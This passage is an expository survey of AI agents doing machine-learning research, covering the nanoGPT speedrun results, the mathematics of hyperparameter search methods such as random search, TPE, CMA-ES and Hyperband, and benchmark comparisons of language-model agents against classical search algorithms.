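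By March 2026 the official list included four records that credited an agent alongside a human. The agents improved memory access, the learning-rate schedule and communication between chips, among other things. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had ignored a setting for months without any human noticing. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but notes that many recent human records were similar. Nobody outside the teams knows how much guidance people gave or how many attempts failed.

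A much larger experiment took place on a separate track of the contest, where contestants may change only the optimizer, starting weights and related hyperparameters. The goal is to reach the target loss in the fewest steps, however long each step takes. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on this track for two weeks. They carried out about 10,000 training runs and used around 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

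The agents were good at trying many settings and combining methods, but they depended on human ideas. After the researchers restarted Claude, it found a variant of Muon in a public proposal and used it in its best recipe. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly just to check progress.

Both agents made errors that a careful experimenter would avoid. They sometimes rejected a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, an unfair comparison that also distorted published studies of optimizers. They also kept adding components and seldom removed any. When the researchers had Claude remove parts that no longer helped and retune some settings, its best result improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

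Newer models did considerably better a few months later. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs with 18 models on the same track. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim by then was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82 percent of that gap, and Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920, closing 54 percent.

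Most models found similar ideas, and the better ones led mainly because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, kept small gains that were not yet significant alone, and retried rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. One late retest saved 31 steps, half the size of Claude's lead over the human record in May.

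The ranking is less certain than the overall improvement. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day. That difference is larger than the gap between many models ranked next to each other, but much smaller than Fable 5's lead of almost 200 steps over Opus 5.

Other results vary widely. Prime Intellect reports that Intology, a company that builds research agents, gave agents about 2.7 days without internet access and found that they recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claims that the company's own system achieved state-of-the-art results in small-model training speed. The tests differ in their models, time limits and starting points, so one percentage can't summarise what agents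 can do in the contest.

None of the 153 runs in August produced a fundamentally new method, and every technique that worked resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the task. The human records offer some support for the second explanation, since contestants on the main track also got most of their speed-up from ideas that came from elsewhere.

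## The mathematics of hyperparameter search

The agents in the nanoGPT contest were best at trying many settings, which a hyperparameter search algorithm also does. The main search methods differ in how they pick the next configuration (one value for every hyperparameter) and how long they train each model.

### Grids and random draws

In a grid search, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter and the program tries every combination. Four values for each of seven hyperparameters would take 4⁷, or 16,384, training runs, so a realistic budget allows only very short lists. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six hyperparameters, where a grid can include only about two values of each because 60^(1/6) is roughly 2.

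Random search draws a new value for every hyperparameter in every trial, so 60 trials test 60 different learning rates. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain the advantage using an example with two hyperparameters, only one of which affects the score much. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of the important hyperparameter, each in three runs that differ only in the other one. Nine random trials test nine values of the important hyperparameter.

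Bergstra and Bengio compared grid search with random search on small neural networks with seven hyperparameters, using eight image-classification tasks from an earlier study. That study had used grids of about 100 trials on average. Eight random trials did as well or better. Bergstra and Bengio then estimated how strongly each hyperparameter affected the score, and found that only one to four mattered on any one task. The learning rate always mattered, but which others did varied from task to task, so no single small grid would have suited every task.

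The chance that random search finds a good configuration is easy to calculate. If 5 percent of configurations count as good, each trial misses with probability 0.95, so

chance of at least one hit in T trials = 1 − 0.95^T

Sixty random trials have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the best 5 percent of configurations, however many hyperparameters there are. But some of those configurations may score well below the best possible, and the good region can be much smaller than 5 percent. Suppose a configuration is good only if every hyperparameter that matters lies in the correct half of its range. With four such hyperparameters, one configuration in 16 is good, and 47 trials give a 95 percent chance of finding one. With ten, the same chance requires about 3,070 trials, according to a formula in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024).

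### Learning from earlier trials

Random search ignores its own results. Bayesian optimization uses them to predict how untried configurations will score. It fits a statistical model to the trials so far, which gives a probability for each possible loss at each configuration, and then picks the configuration that looks most promising by some formula. A common one is the expected improvement:

EI(x) = ∫ (y* − y) p(y | x) dy, over all y below y*

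Here y* is the loss to beat and p(y | x) is the predicted probability density of loss y for configuration x. Suppose one configuration has a 60 percent chance of lowering the loss by 0.01, and another has a 10 percent chance of lowering it by 0.10. Their expected improvements are 0.006 and 0.010, so the formula ranks the second higher. Ranking by probability of improvement alone would put the first higher.

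The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a widely used version. After some random trials, it sorts the results and splits them into a small group of better trials and a larger group of worse ones. For each group, it places a small bell curve over every trial and adds the curves up, which shows where that group's trials are concentrated. It then draws candidates from the better group's curve and trains the one with the highest value of

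r(x) = density of better trials at x ÷ density of worse trials at x

If the better trials cluster around a learning rate of 0.003 and the worse ones are scattered evenly, the next trial will probably be near 0.003. The algorithm then adds the new result to the record and splits the trials again.

Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, notes that this ratio ranks candidates by their probability of improvement, so TPE tends to search close to earlier successes. The size of the better group affects the strength of this tendency. On one test function, TPE needed about 500 trials to find the best region when the better group was a fixed fraction of all trials, but only about 100 when the fraction shrank as trials accumulated.

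CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, moves a cloud of configurations towards better scores. It draws each configuration x from a normal distribution:

x = m + σ × N(0, C)

The mean m is the center of the cloud, the step size σ sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix C sets its shape. The algorithm updates all three after each batch of trials (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*). It first moves the mean to a weighted average of the best trials, typically the better half, with the most weight on the best one.

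Next it changes the shape. Suppose high learning rates work only with large batches, so that good configurations lie along a diagonal. A round cloud would waste most of its draws. When a step y succeeds, the algorithm makes similar steps more likely, in the simplest version by

C ← (1 − c)C + c × yyᵀ

where c sets how fast the shape changes. After several successful diagonal steps, the cloud stretches along the diagonal.

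Finally, the algorithm adds up the recent movements of the mean. If they point in similar directions, the total is longer than expected by chance, and σ grows so that the cloud can cover the same distance in fewer steps. If they cancel out, σ shrinks. The algorithm can still miss the best answer, because the cloud can settle in a region that is better than its surroundings but worse than another region.

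### Stopping poor trials early

A search can also save compute by abandoning bad runs. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) builds on successive halving, which trains many configurations briefly, discards the worst and trains the rest for longer. In the paper's example, 81 configurations train for one pass through the data. The best 27 continue to three passes, the best 9 to nine, the best 3 to 27, and the last one to 81.

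If we count each round as fresh training, as the budget does, every round takes 81 passes, and the five rounds together take 405, as many as training five configurations in full. Five random configurations have a 23 percent chance of including one of the best 5 percent, while 81 have a 98 percent chance. The comparison assumes that the configurations with the best early scores will also be the best after full training, which may be false because loss curves can cross later.

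Nobody knows in advance how early it is safe to judge a configuration, so Hyperband tries several schedules with roughly equal budgets. The most aggressive starts with 81 configurations, the next starts with 27 that each get three passes, and the last trains five in full. In a test on handwritten digits, the schedule that started with 27 did best. Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well, without anyone having to choose a schedule in advance.

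### Why gains shrink

All these methods gain less from each additional trial. In the simplest case, the trials are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 100 trials is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9, so the extra 9,900 trials add less than the first 100 did.

New records also become rarer. Each of the first n independent trials is equally likely to be the best so far, so the nth sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 5 for the first 100 trials and 7.5 for the first 1,000. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores.

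Unlike a normal distribution, real hyperparameter scores have an upper limit, which is the score of the best configuration. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) works out how random search approaches that limit. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. The share of configurations whose loss is within a small gap of the best is then proportional to gap^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. After k trials, the typical remaining gap is proportional to k^(−2/γ). If γ is 4, making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many trials.

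The table compares these cases with a heavy-tailed one, the Pareto distribution. The bounded column leaves out random variation between runs and gives the gap as a share of the full range of scores on the curve.

| Independent trials | Normal: average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Bounded, γ = 4: typical gap left | Pareto, exponent 2: typical best, relative to the minimum | Expected records |
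|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 26% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8% | 12 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6% | 38 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8% | 120 | 9.8 |

To test the theory, Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of three settings: a language model with 33 million weights, a larger one adapted to a reasoning task, and an image classifier. With random variation added, the formula closely matched the results of the best 34 to 57 percent of configurations, so it described almost the whole search after the first few trials. The models were small, but the hyperparameter ranges were as broad as those people typically use to tune a new model.

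A long search can also keep producing better scores after real improvement has stopped, because results vary randomly between training runs. Lourie and colleagues retrained several image-classifier configurations 128 times each. Except among the poor configurations, the error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of 100 runs with identical hyperparameters would look about 0.3 points better than average through luck alone.

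Adaptive methods do better than random search, but their gains also shrink. For an ideal bowl-shaped loss with ten hyperparameters and no random variation, a rate given by Hansen implies that a well-tuned evolution strategy can reduce the remaining gap to the optimum by a factor of about 1.65 every ten trials. The first ten trials remove 39 percent of the original gap, the next ten 24 percent and the next ten 14 percent. Random search would be far slower, and neither method can go below the minimum loss.

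In the nanoGPT contest, too, the average gain shrank even though each entry built on the last. Building on earlier entries let contestants set 77 records in under two years, whereas it would take about 10³³ independent trials to produce that many on average.

The best score depends on the number of trials, so a single best score is a poor basis for comparing methods. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the one the researchers used. According to *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), the language model RoBERTa outperformed the earlier BERT partly because its developers had a larger tuning budget. Plotting each model's expected best score against the tuning budget would help separate the effect of the extra tuning from the effects of the other changes.

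### When one find outweighs the rest

The arithmetic is different if payoffs have a heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, a payoff ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, so a search with a hundred times as many trials will typically find a best payoff ten times as large. The typical best rises from 12 with 100 trials to 120 with 10,000. The best payoff also has a one in four chance of being more than twice as large as the second best.

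A heavy tail in the payoffs changes the size of records but not their number, so counting how often a field sets records can't show whether the tail is heavy.

Whether a distribution has a heavy tail also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the gains from new ideas, counted in doublings of efficiency, follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.72. The same gains follow the Pareto distribution above when they are expressed as factors. Each tenfold increase in trials then multiplies the typical best factor by 3.2, which is the same as adding about 1.7 doublings. The same results can therefore look like accelerating success when measured in factors and diminishing returns when measured in doublings.

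Tuning hyperparameters within a fixed range can't produce heavy-tailed payoffs, because the best setting in that range limits the gain. If machine learning has such payoffs, they must come from ideas that change the search space.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, argues that most innovation comes in small steps. If AI is similar, one laboratory's discovery would rarely put it far ahead of the others. A critic can reply that a few large innovations may still supply most of the total gain, even if most innovations are small. Yudkowsky's examples of nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane can also be read as replies, because crossing a single threshold mattered more in those cases than many earlier refinements.

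The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Large jumps accounted for only a small part of the progress in AI Impacts' historical trends, but in machine learning, a few changes accounted for almost half of the doublings in the nanoGPT contest and most of those in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

Both machine learning results probably overstate the concentration, because the reconstruction left out many untested small inventions and the contest began from outdated code. Hanson is probably right about the typical innovation, but the records don't support the stronger claim that large lumps contribute little.

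### Three other routes to a jump

A search can also produce a jump without a heavy tail if it moves from settings where training fails to settings where it works. A language model that gives equal probability to 50,000 possible pieces of text has a loss of 10.8, and a failed run may do no better. A working run of the nanoGPT model reaches 3.28, after which most tuning changes only the second or third decimal place. The smooth bowl exists only among the settings that work. Lourie and colleagues cite work that found a fractal-like boundary between working and failing settings, so a slight change in one hyperparameter might decide whether training succeeds.

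In most searches this jump comes in the first few trials and nobody counts it as progress. It matters more when a single fault has made a region of settings unusable. In experiments with the Sophia optimizer, for example, high learning rates were unstable, probably because the software hadn't fully shuffled the data. Someone who fixed the shuffling could have used settings that had always failed before.

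Widening the search can also bring progress. More trials bring a search closer to the best configuration in its range, but a new option can make a better configuration available. Bergstra and Bengio saw this on a small scale when they let random search also choose how to preprocess the images. It then needed 32 trials instead of 8 to beat the earlier grid searches consistently, because many of the new options were harmful. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than the narrower search had.

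The space of possible programs is vastly larger than the space of numerical hyperparameters. If each of ten lines of code had 100 possible versions, there would be 10²⁰ programs, and most of them would fail. Programs also have no scale like the learning rate's, where a small change usually has a small effect. Random sampling would be almost useless, so a search over programs needs a source of plausible changes, such as a person who knows the literature or a language model trained on it.

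The last route is to correct a setting that everyone shared. If every laboratory fixes one hyperparameter at the same poor value, they can all search the other hyperparameters thoroughly and still reach the same limit. More trials don't help until somebody varies the fixed value. The whole gain then arrives at once, and an observer could mistake it for the result of a major invention. Two costly examples were the setting that Chinchilla corrected and the GPT-3 learning rate that researchers had copied for AdamW.

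### Tuning small models for large ones

Shared errors are most likely to persist in the largest models, because developers can barely search hyperparameters at that size. Sixty full-size trials would take as much compute as training 60 final models, while 60 trials that each use a thousandth of the compute would add only 6 percent to the compute needed for one. Developers therefore tune small models and transfer the settings to large ones.

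The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the model, so copying it from a small model to a larger one can fail. In 2021, Yang and colleagues addressed this with maximal update parametrization, which rescales the learning rates and starting weights so that the best values stay about the same as a model gets wider.

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. An optimizer such as AdamW changes every weight by roughly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. One step therefore changes the sum about twice as much in a layer with twice as many inputs. To compensate, the method divides the learning rate of the inner layers by their width. If 0.008 is best for a model of width 256, the corresponding rate at width 4,096 is 0.0005.

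The starting weights need a different correction. Because they are random, many of their contributions cancel out, and the sum grows only with the square root of the width, so their typical size should shrink by the same factor. Input and output layers follow different rules. The name refers to the aim of letting every layer change as much as possible without its output growing out of control in wider models.

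Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these rules. Qiu and colleagues' version also covers depth and weight decay, while the Hyperball method of Wen, Dang and colleagues has no weight decay to transfer. The dispute over Muon's shrinking advantage showed that a developer with poor transfer rules could easily reject a good optimizer because it seemed to stop working at scale.

Lourie and colleagues point out that the 2021 method covers settings such as the learning rate and starting weights, but offers no general theory of the rest. Even if the learning rate transfers perfectly, developers must still choose the architecture and the mix of data, and the best choice for a small model may be wrong for a large one.

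The formula for scale-dependent gains shows how misleading small trials could be. Suppose a new architecture overtakes the old one at 10²¹ FLOPs and the ratio of the exponents is 0.8. In a trial at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, its compute-equivalent gain is (10⁻³)^0.2, or 0.25, so it needs four times as much compute as the old design to perform equally well. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, its gain is 10. A laboratory that kept only the winners of its small trials would discard the new architecture, however carefully the laboratory had tuned both designs.

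Testing each idea at several sizes would help, because it would show the new design's disadvantage shrinking as compute grew. But in this example the disadvantage would shrink by a factor of only 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, and a modest tuning error at one size could hide that trend. Small trials can also overstate an idea's value, as with the data filters whose benefit disappeared when Mohri and colleagues trained larger models for long enough.

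## Head-to-head tests: people, search algorithms and language-model agents

Search algorithms began to beat hand-tuned settings more than a decade ago, though the comparisons were seldom fair. In 2012 Snoek and colleagues used Bayesian optimization to retune a small image classifier. A human expert had found its existing settings, the best known at the time. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, the algorithm's settings lowered the test error by 3 percentage points. Later tests used larger systems, and since 2026 they have included language-model agents that can rewrite the training code.

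### AlphaGo and the 2020 challenge

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and many hyperparameters governed this search. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned these hyperparameters, three to ten at a time.

The team first tried a grid, changing one setting at a time. They played 1,000 games for each value, which took 6.7 hours on 400 chips. At that rate, testing five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days. With Bayesian optimization, they played 50 games per configuration. A win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 games. The algorithm can tolerate the extra noise because its statistical model combines the results of similar configurations.

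Two rounds of tuning before the match raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50 percent to 63.2 and 64.4 percent. The team also tuned a formula for dividing thinking time between moves, and this version won 66.5 percent of games against one that spent 30 seconds on every move. The paper's abstract gives 66.5 percent as the win rate after tuning the whole program before the match, but in the detailed results it comes from the time formula alone. The gains were larger for fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games, where the best was 300 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 85 percent of games.

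The best settings were very different from those the team had chosen by hand. Many depended on one another, so no one could find them by changing one setting at a time, or in some cases even two.

People still decided what the algorithm could search. AlphaGo judged positions in two ways, with a neural network and by quickly playing the game out to the end, and early versions combined the two judgments in a fixed ratio. The team wrote a formula that let the ratio change during the game, but two of its parameters were so closely linked that hand tuning failed. Plots of the algorithm's results showed that the good configurations all had nearly the same ratio around move 150. The team centered the formula on that move, which removed the link. Over time, tuning gave the neural network more and more weight, and the team eventually dropped the quick games from later versions.

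DeepMind's case study shows that an algorithm improved on hand-tuned settings, but the comparison was unequal because nobody gave a person the same number of games to continue tuning by hand.

A public challenge in 2020 compared algorithms with one another more carefully. Contestants submitted programs to tune standard machine learning models on real datasets, and the organizers ran the programs on hidden problems without human intervention. According to one entrant's account, *Solving Black-Box Optimization Challenge via Learning Search Space Partition* (2020), a program received only the type and range of each hyperparameter and had a small number of trials. The organizers' main finding was that Bayesian optimization tuned hyperparameters better than random search (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*,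 2021).

*Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports that combinations of several algorithms tended to beat single ones, as did methods that reused experience from earlier tuning problems. A language model might provide similar experience, because it was trained on descriptions of many earlier experiments.

### How autoresearch works

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple program for testing this idea. An agent reads a training script and the results of earlier experiments, makes one change to the script, and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the loss on held-out text falls, and otherwise restores the previous script. The agent can change the architecture, the optimizer or any hyperparameter, but not the data or how the program measures the loss.

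The keep-or-revert rule is easy to follow, but an agent that tries two changes separately will reject both if they help only in combination. This would have happened with some of AlphaGo's settings. In the nanoGPT contest, Claude Fable 5 found such pairs by deliberately testing changes together.

The five-minute limit also favors changes that help early in training. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, Wijaya (2026) checked this by training 20 architectures on text descriptions of molecules for five minutes and again for two hours. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.54. A short test can therefore identify much better designs, but it is unreliable when designs are close in performance.

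Karpathy reported that an agent found about 20 changes worth keeping in nanochat, a model he had already tuned by hand, and that together they shortened the training run by about 11 percent. If all 20 had contributed equally, each would have saved about 0.6 percent, similar to the small steps late in the nanoGPT contest. This suggests that even an experienced person misses many small gains. But it is Karpathy's own account of a single project, and it doesn't show what he would have found with the same number of additional experiments.

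He also thinks older neural architecture search, in which a program chooses designs from a fixed set, is far weaker than an agent that can write any code. An agent does have more options, but whether they help depends on how well it chooses among them.

### Nine methods on one task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare agents directly with search algorithms. They automatically extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script and set a range for each by hand. The hyperparameters included the number of layers, the batch size, several learning rates and the pattern of long and short attention.

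Each of nine methods had 24 hours of training time on one chip, enough for almost 300 five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated every search with three random seeds. The methods fell into three groups:

- **Four search algorithms.** These were random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees.
- **Four methods that rely on a language model.** One agent could choose only values for the 14 hyperparameters, while another could edit the training code. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how untried settings will score.
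- **One hybrid, named Centaur.** It combines CMA-ES with a language model.

The score is bits per byte, a form of the loss that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into pieces:

bits per byte = loss per piece ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per piece)

Dividing the loss by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. If the loss is 3.1 and an average piece is 4.5 bytes long, the score is about 0.99. Lower scores are better. All nine methods started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991.

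| Method | Language model | Mean score ± standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
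| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen 27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | Qwen 27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed space, the algorithms that learned from earlier trials clearly beat the language models. TPE lowered the score by about 0.014, while the agent limited to the same 14 settings lowered it by less than 0.001. The agent made much smaller changes between trials than TPE, so it never moved far from the default. A person might be just as cautious with good starting settings, but such small changes make poor use of almost 300 trials.

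The agent did better when it could edit the code, especially with a better language model. The code-editing agent made no measurable progress with Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, but roughly matched TPE with Opus 4.6. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the open Qwen 27B, and one of Google's cheaper models wrote scripts that failed in about 90 percent of trials.

The scores span a narrow range, and the best average is only 1.7 percent below the default. If loss falls with compute at the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues mention, this improvement would be equivalent to using about 40 percent more compute, which is a useful gain but less than a doubling.

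Several differences between methods are too small to mean much. TPE, the code-editing agent with Opus, and Centaur with Qwen 27B are within 0.0007 of one another, while the standard deviation across TPE runs was 0.0019. CMA-ES scored 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst. Centaur with Opus beat TPE by 0.0029, slightly more than twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests a real advantage, but three runs of each method are too few to confirm it.

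The default settings reflect Karpathy's judgment, but they don't count as a human competitor because neither he nor anyone else got 24 hours of training time to improve them for this test.

### What memory failures explain

A trial fails if the model needs more memory than the chip has. Ferreira and colleagues gave these trials a score of 100 so that the algorithms would learn to avoid similar settings. They argue that avoiding these failures mattered more than trying a wide variety of configurations.

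The failure rates support part of this argument. The original version of LLAMBO received the history of earlier failures but still ran out of memory in 48 percent of trials, only a little less often than random search, which does not learn from earlier trials. Its language model seems to have had trouble inferring from a long list of results which combinations were too large. The later version failed even more often, but its language model made predictions without seeing the failed trials. TPE and CMA-ES failed much less often than either version.

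But failures took up little of the available time, because a failed trial ended in less than 30 seconds. Random search made 568 attempts per run, and about 250 succeeded. TPE completed about 280 trials. That difference is too small to explain why TPE improved on the default by almost four times as much as random search did.

Two methods are exceptions to the pattern. SMAC failed in 36 percent of trials and still beat CMA-ES on average, while the agent limited to 14 settings almost never failed and had the worst score. A high failure rate is therefore better seen as a sign that a method is not learning from its results than as the main cause of a poor score. A low rate may only mean that the method is staying close to a safe starting point.

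### Centaur and the division of work

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial. In 30 percent of trials, the language model receives this proposal, recent results, and the current center, width and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from, and it can replace the proposal. CMA-ES learns from every trial, including those where the language model chose the configuration.

The language model almost always replaced CMA-ES's proposal. In one case, CMA-ES had proposed a batch size of 61 and long attention in every layer. The language model changed these to 64, which suits the chip's hardware better, and to short attention, which uses less memory. The new configuration got the best score of that run so far. CMA-ES could have found these advantages only by trial and error.

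Centaur did better on average than CMA-ES alone, and its results varied much less between seeds. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined in detail, the language model chose 32 percent of the configurations but produced 25 percent of the new best scores, so its choices were less likely than those of CMA-ES to set a new best. Its suggestions may instead have helped by moving CMA-ES's search to better regions.

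Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen 27B chose 80 percent of the configurations, the average score was 0.9902, worse than random search and close to the default. With Qwen 0.8B it was 0.9849. Only two runs used this setting, but the decline was much larger than the usual variation between seeds.

The same experiment makes it harder to credit Centaur's best score to the quality of Opus 4.6. With Qwen 0.8B choosing only 10 percent of the configurations, Centaur scored 0.9744, almost the same as with Opus choosing 30 percent. The researchers settled on 10 percent after trying five different shares, with two runs of each, so the score may be partly luck. Still, how the work is divided between the algorithm and the language model seems to matter at least as much as which language model is used.

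The budget also excludes the time language models take to respond. The comparison is therefore fair in training time but not in money, because a TPE user could spend what it costs to run Opus on more trials.

### When changing the architecture matters more

Two other studies found cases in which architecture mattered far more than tuning. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for a model to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose from six pretrained models for turning images into numbers, five ways of combining information over time, and various training settings. Among 838 experiments, architecture explained 94 percent of the variance in scores and hyperparameters 6 percent.

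The 94 percent figure is a ratio:

share explained = variance between the averages of the architectures ÷ total variance

This share depends heavily on which architectures the agents tried. Suppose two architectures average 0.50 and 0.90, and tuning moves each score up or down by 0.03. Architecture then explains 98 percent of the variance. If the averages are 0.88 and 0.90, it explains only 10 percent, although tuning has the same effect. A large share can therefore result from including some very bad architectures, even if there is much to gain from tuning the best one.

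That seems to explain much of the result. When Li took an equal number of experiments from each architecture, the share fell from 94 to 50 percent. Among experiments that used the best pretrained model, which was designed for video, the choice of how to combine information over time explained only 3.5 percent. Most of the effect came from choosing that model over ones trained on still images, which was a valuable decision, though the agents made it from a list of options.

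Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 trials, the agents had reached a score of 0.985 and random search 0.965. But the count for the agents began late in the project, after they had seen the results of thousands of experiments. The paper also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

The most abrupt gains in the project came from fixing software faults. The program had silently ignored the agents' choices for two parts of the model and had evaluated models incorrectly. Over three days in February, people fixed four faults, and the best reported score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. Part of that rise came from correcting the evaluation, not from better models. The agents had written thousands of configurations without noticing that the program was ignoring some of their choices. More search could not have solved this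 problem, because the faults had removed some of the options the agents thought they were testing.

Wijaya separated the effects of architecture and tuning more carefully. One of two GPT-5.4 agents could change anything in an autoresearch-style script, while the other could change only settings such as learning rates and batch size. Wijaya attributed the restricted agent's improvement to tuning, and any further improvement by the unrestricted agent to architecture.

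For English text, the average score fell from 1.153 bits per byte with the default script to 1.147 with tuning and 1.123 with full freedom. Architecture accounted for 81 percent of the improvement. For molecules written as strings of characters, the restricted agent did better, scoring 0.581 against the unrestricted agent's 0.586. Wijaya suggests that the default architecture was already good enough for these short, simple strings, so changing it wasted trials. A third test, on proteins, was inconclusive.

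These results disagree with those of Ferreira and colleagues less than they seem to. Wijaya counts the number of layers, model width and attention pattern as architecture, but Ferreira and colleagues included all three among their 14 hyperparameters. TPE or CMA-ES could therefore have produced some of the gain that Wijaya credits to architecture, given a suitable fixed search space.

Wijaya's experiment is also a limited test of Karpathy's view of older architecture search. A simple program drew architectures at random from a menu and left the other settings at their defaults. On English text, the unrestricted agent made faster progress on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with five runs of the agent and three of the random program. The menu contained only a few kinds of choice, and the program didn't learn from its results, so stronger architecture search might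 have done better.

Researchers already knew several of the agent's successful changes, such as a gated activation function like the SwiGLU in the ablation experiments. Wijaya's agents widened the search beyond the original script, but they mostly used ideas from the literature, as the agents in the nanoGPT contest did.

### When only a few trials are possible

Prior knowledge is most useful before an algorithm has seen many results. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Yitao Li (2026) gave agents based on Opus 4.6 several small tuning problems and used a keep-or-revert rule much like Karpathy's. When adapting a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, the agents averaged 92.4 percent accuracy after about nine training runs, while TPE reached 92.2 percent after 20. On a problem with census data, the agents' best result matched that of CMA-ES but took a third as many evaluations.

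Most of the agents' improvement came in the first round. The training log showed that the language model was learning too slowly, so the agents raised the learning rate along with several other settings. Algorithms such as TPE usually begin with random trials rather than an informed guess like this.

The agents' advantage was speed rather than a better final result. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is about two of the 872 test reviews. On an image-classification problem, the agents averaged 85.2 percent after about eight trials, while random search reached 85.5 percent after 30, even though more than half of its trials failed badly. An agent is therefore useful when each trial takes a lot of computation, but its early lead may disappear if the search can continue.

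This helps explain why TPE and CMA-ES did so much better against language models in the 24-hour test. Almost 300 trials were enough for them to find what a language model might have suggested at the start, and then to make finer adjustments.

### Giving an agent a surrogate model

An agent can also use a search algorithm as a tool. Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, built Sara, an agent with access to a surrogate model, the statistical model that Bayesian optimization uses to predict untried results. Sara can get predictions or suggested settings, narrow the search range, and accept or reject each suggestion. In Centaur, by contrast, a fixed rule determines how often the language model is used.

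The researchers tested Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than the models in the 24-hour test. One set of problems was to choose hyperparameters for neural networks on three datasets. The table shows the typical gap between each method's final result and the best known result, so a smaller number is better. Ax is a widely used program for Bayesian optimization, and Sobol spreads its trials evenly without learning from them.

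| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
| LLAMBO with Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur with Opus 4.8 | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara with Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara with GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

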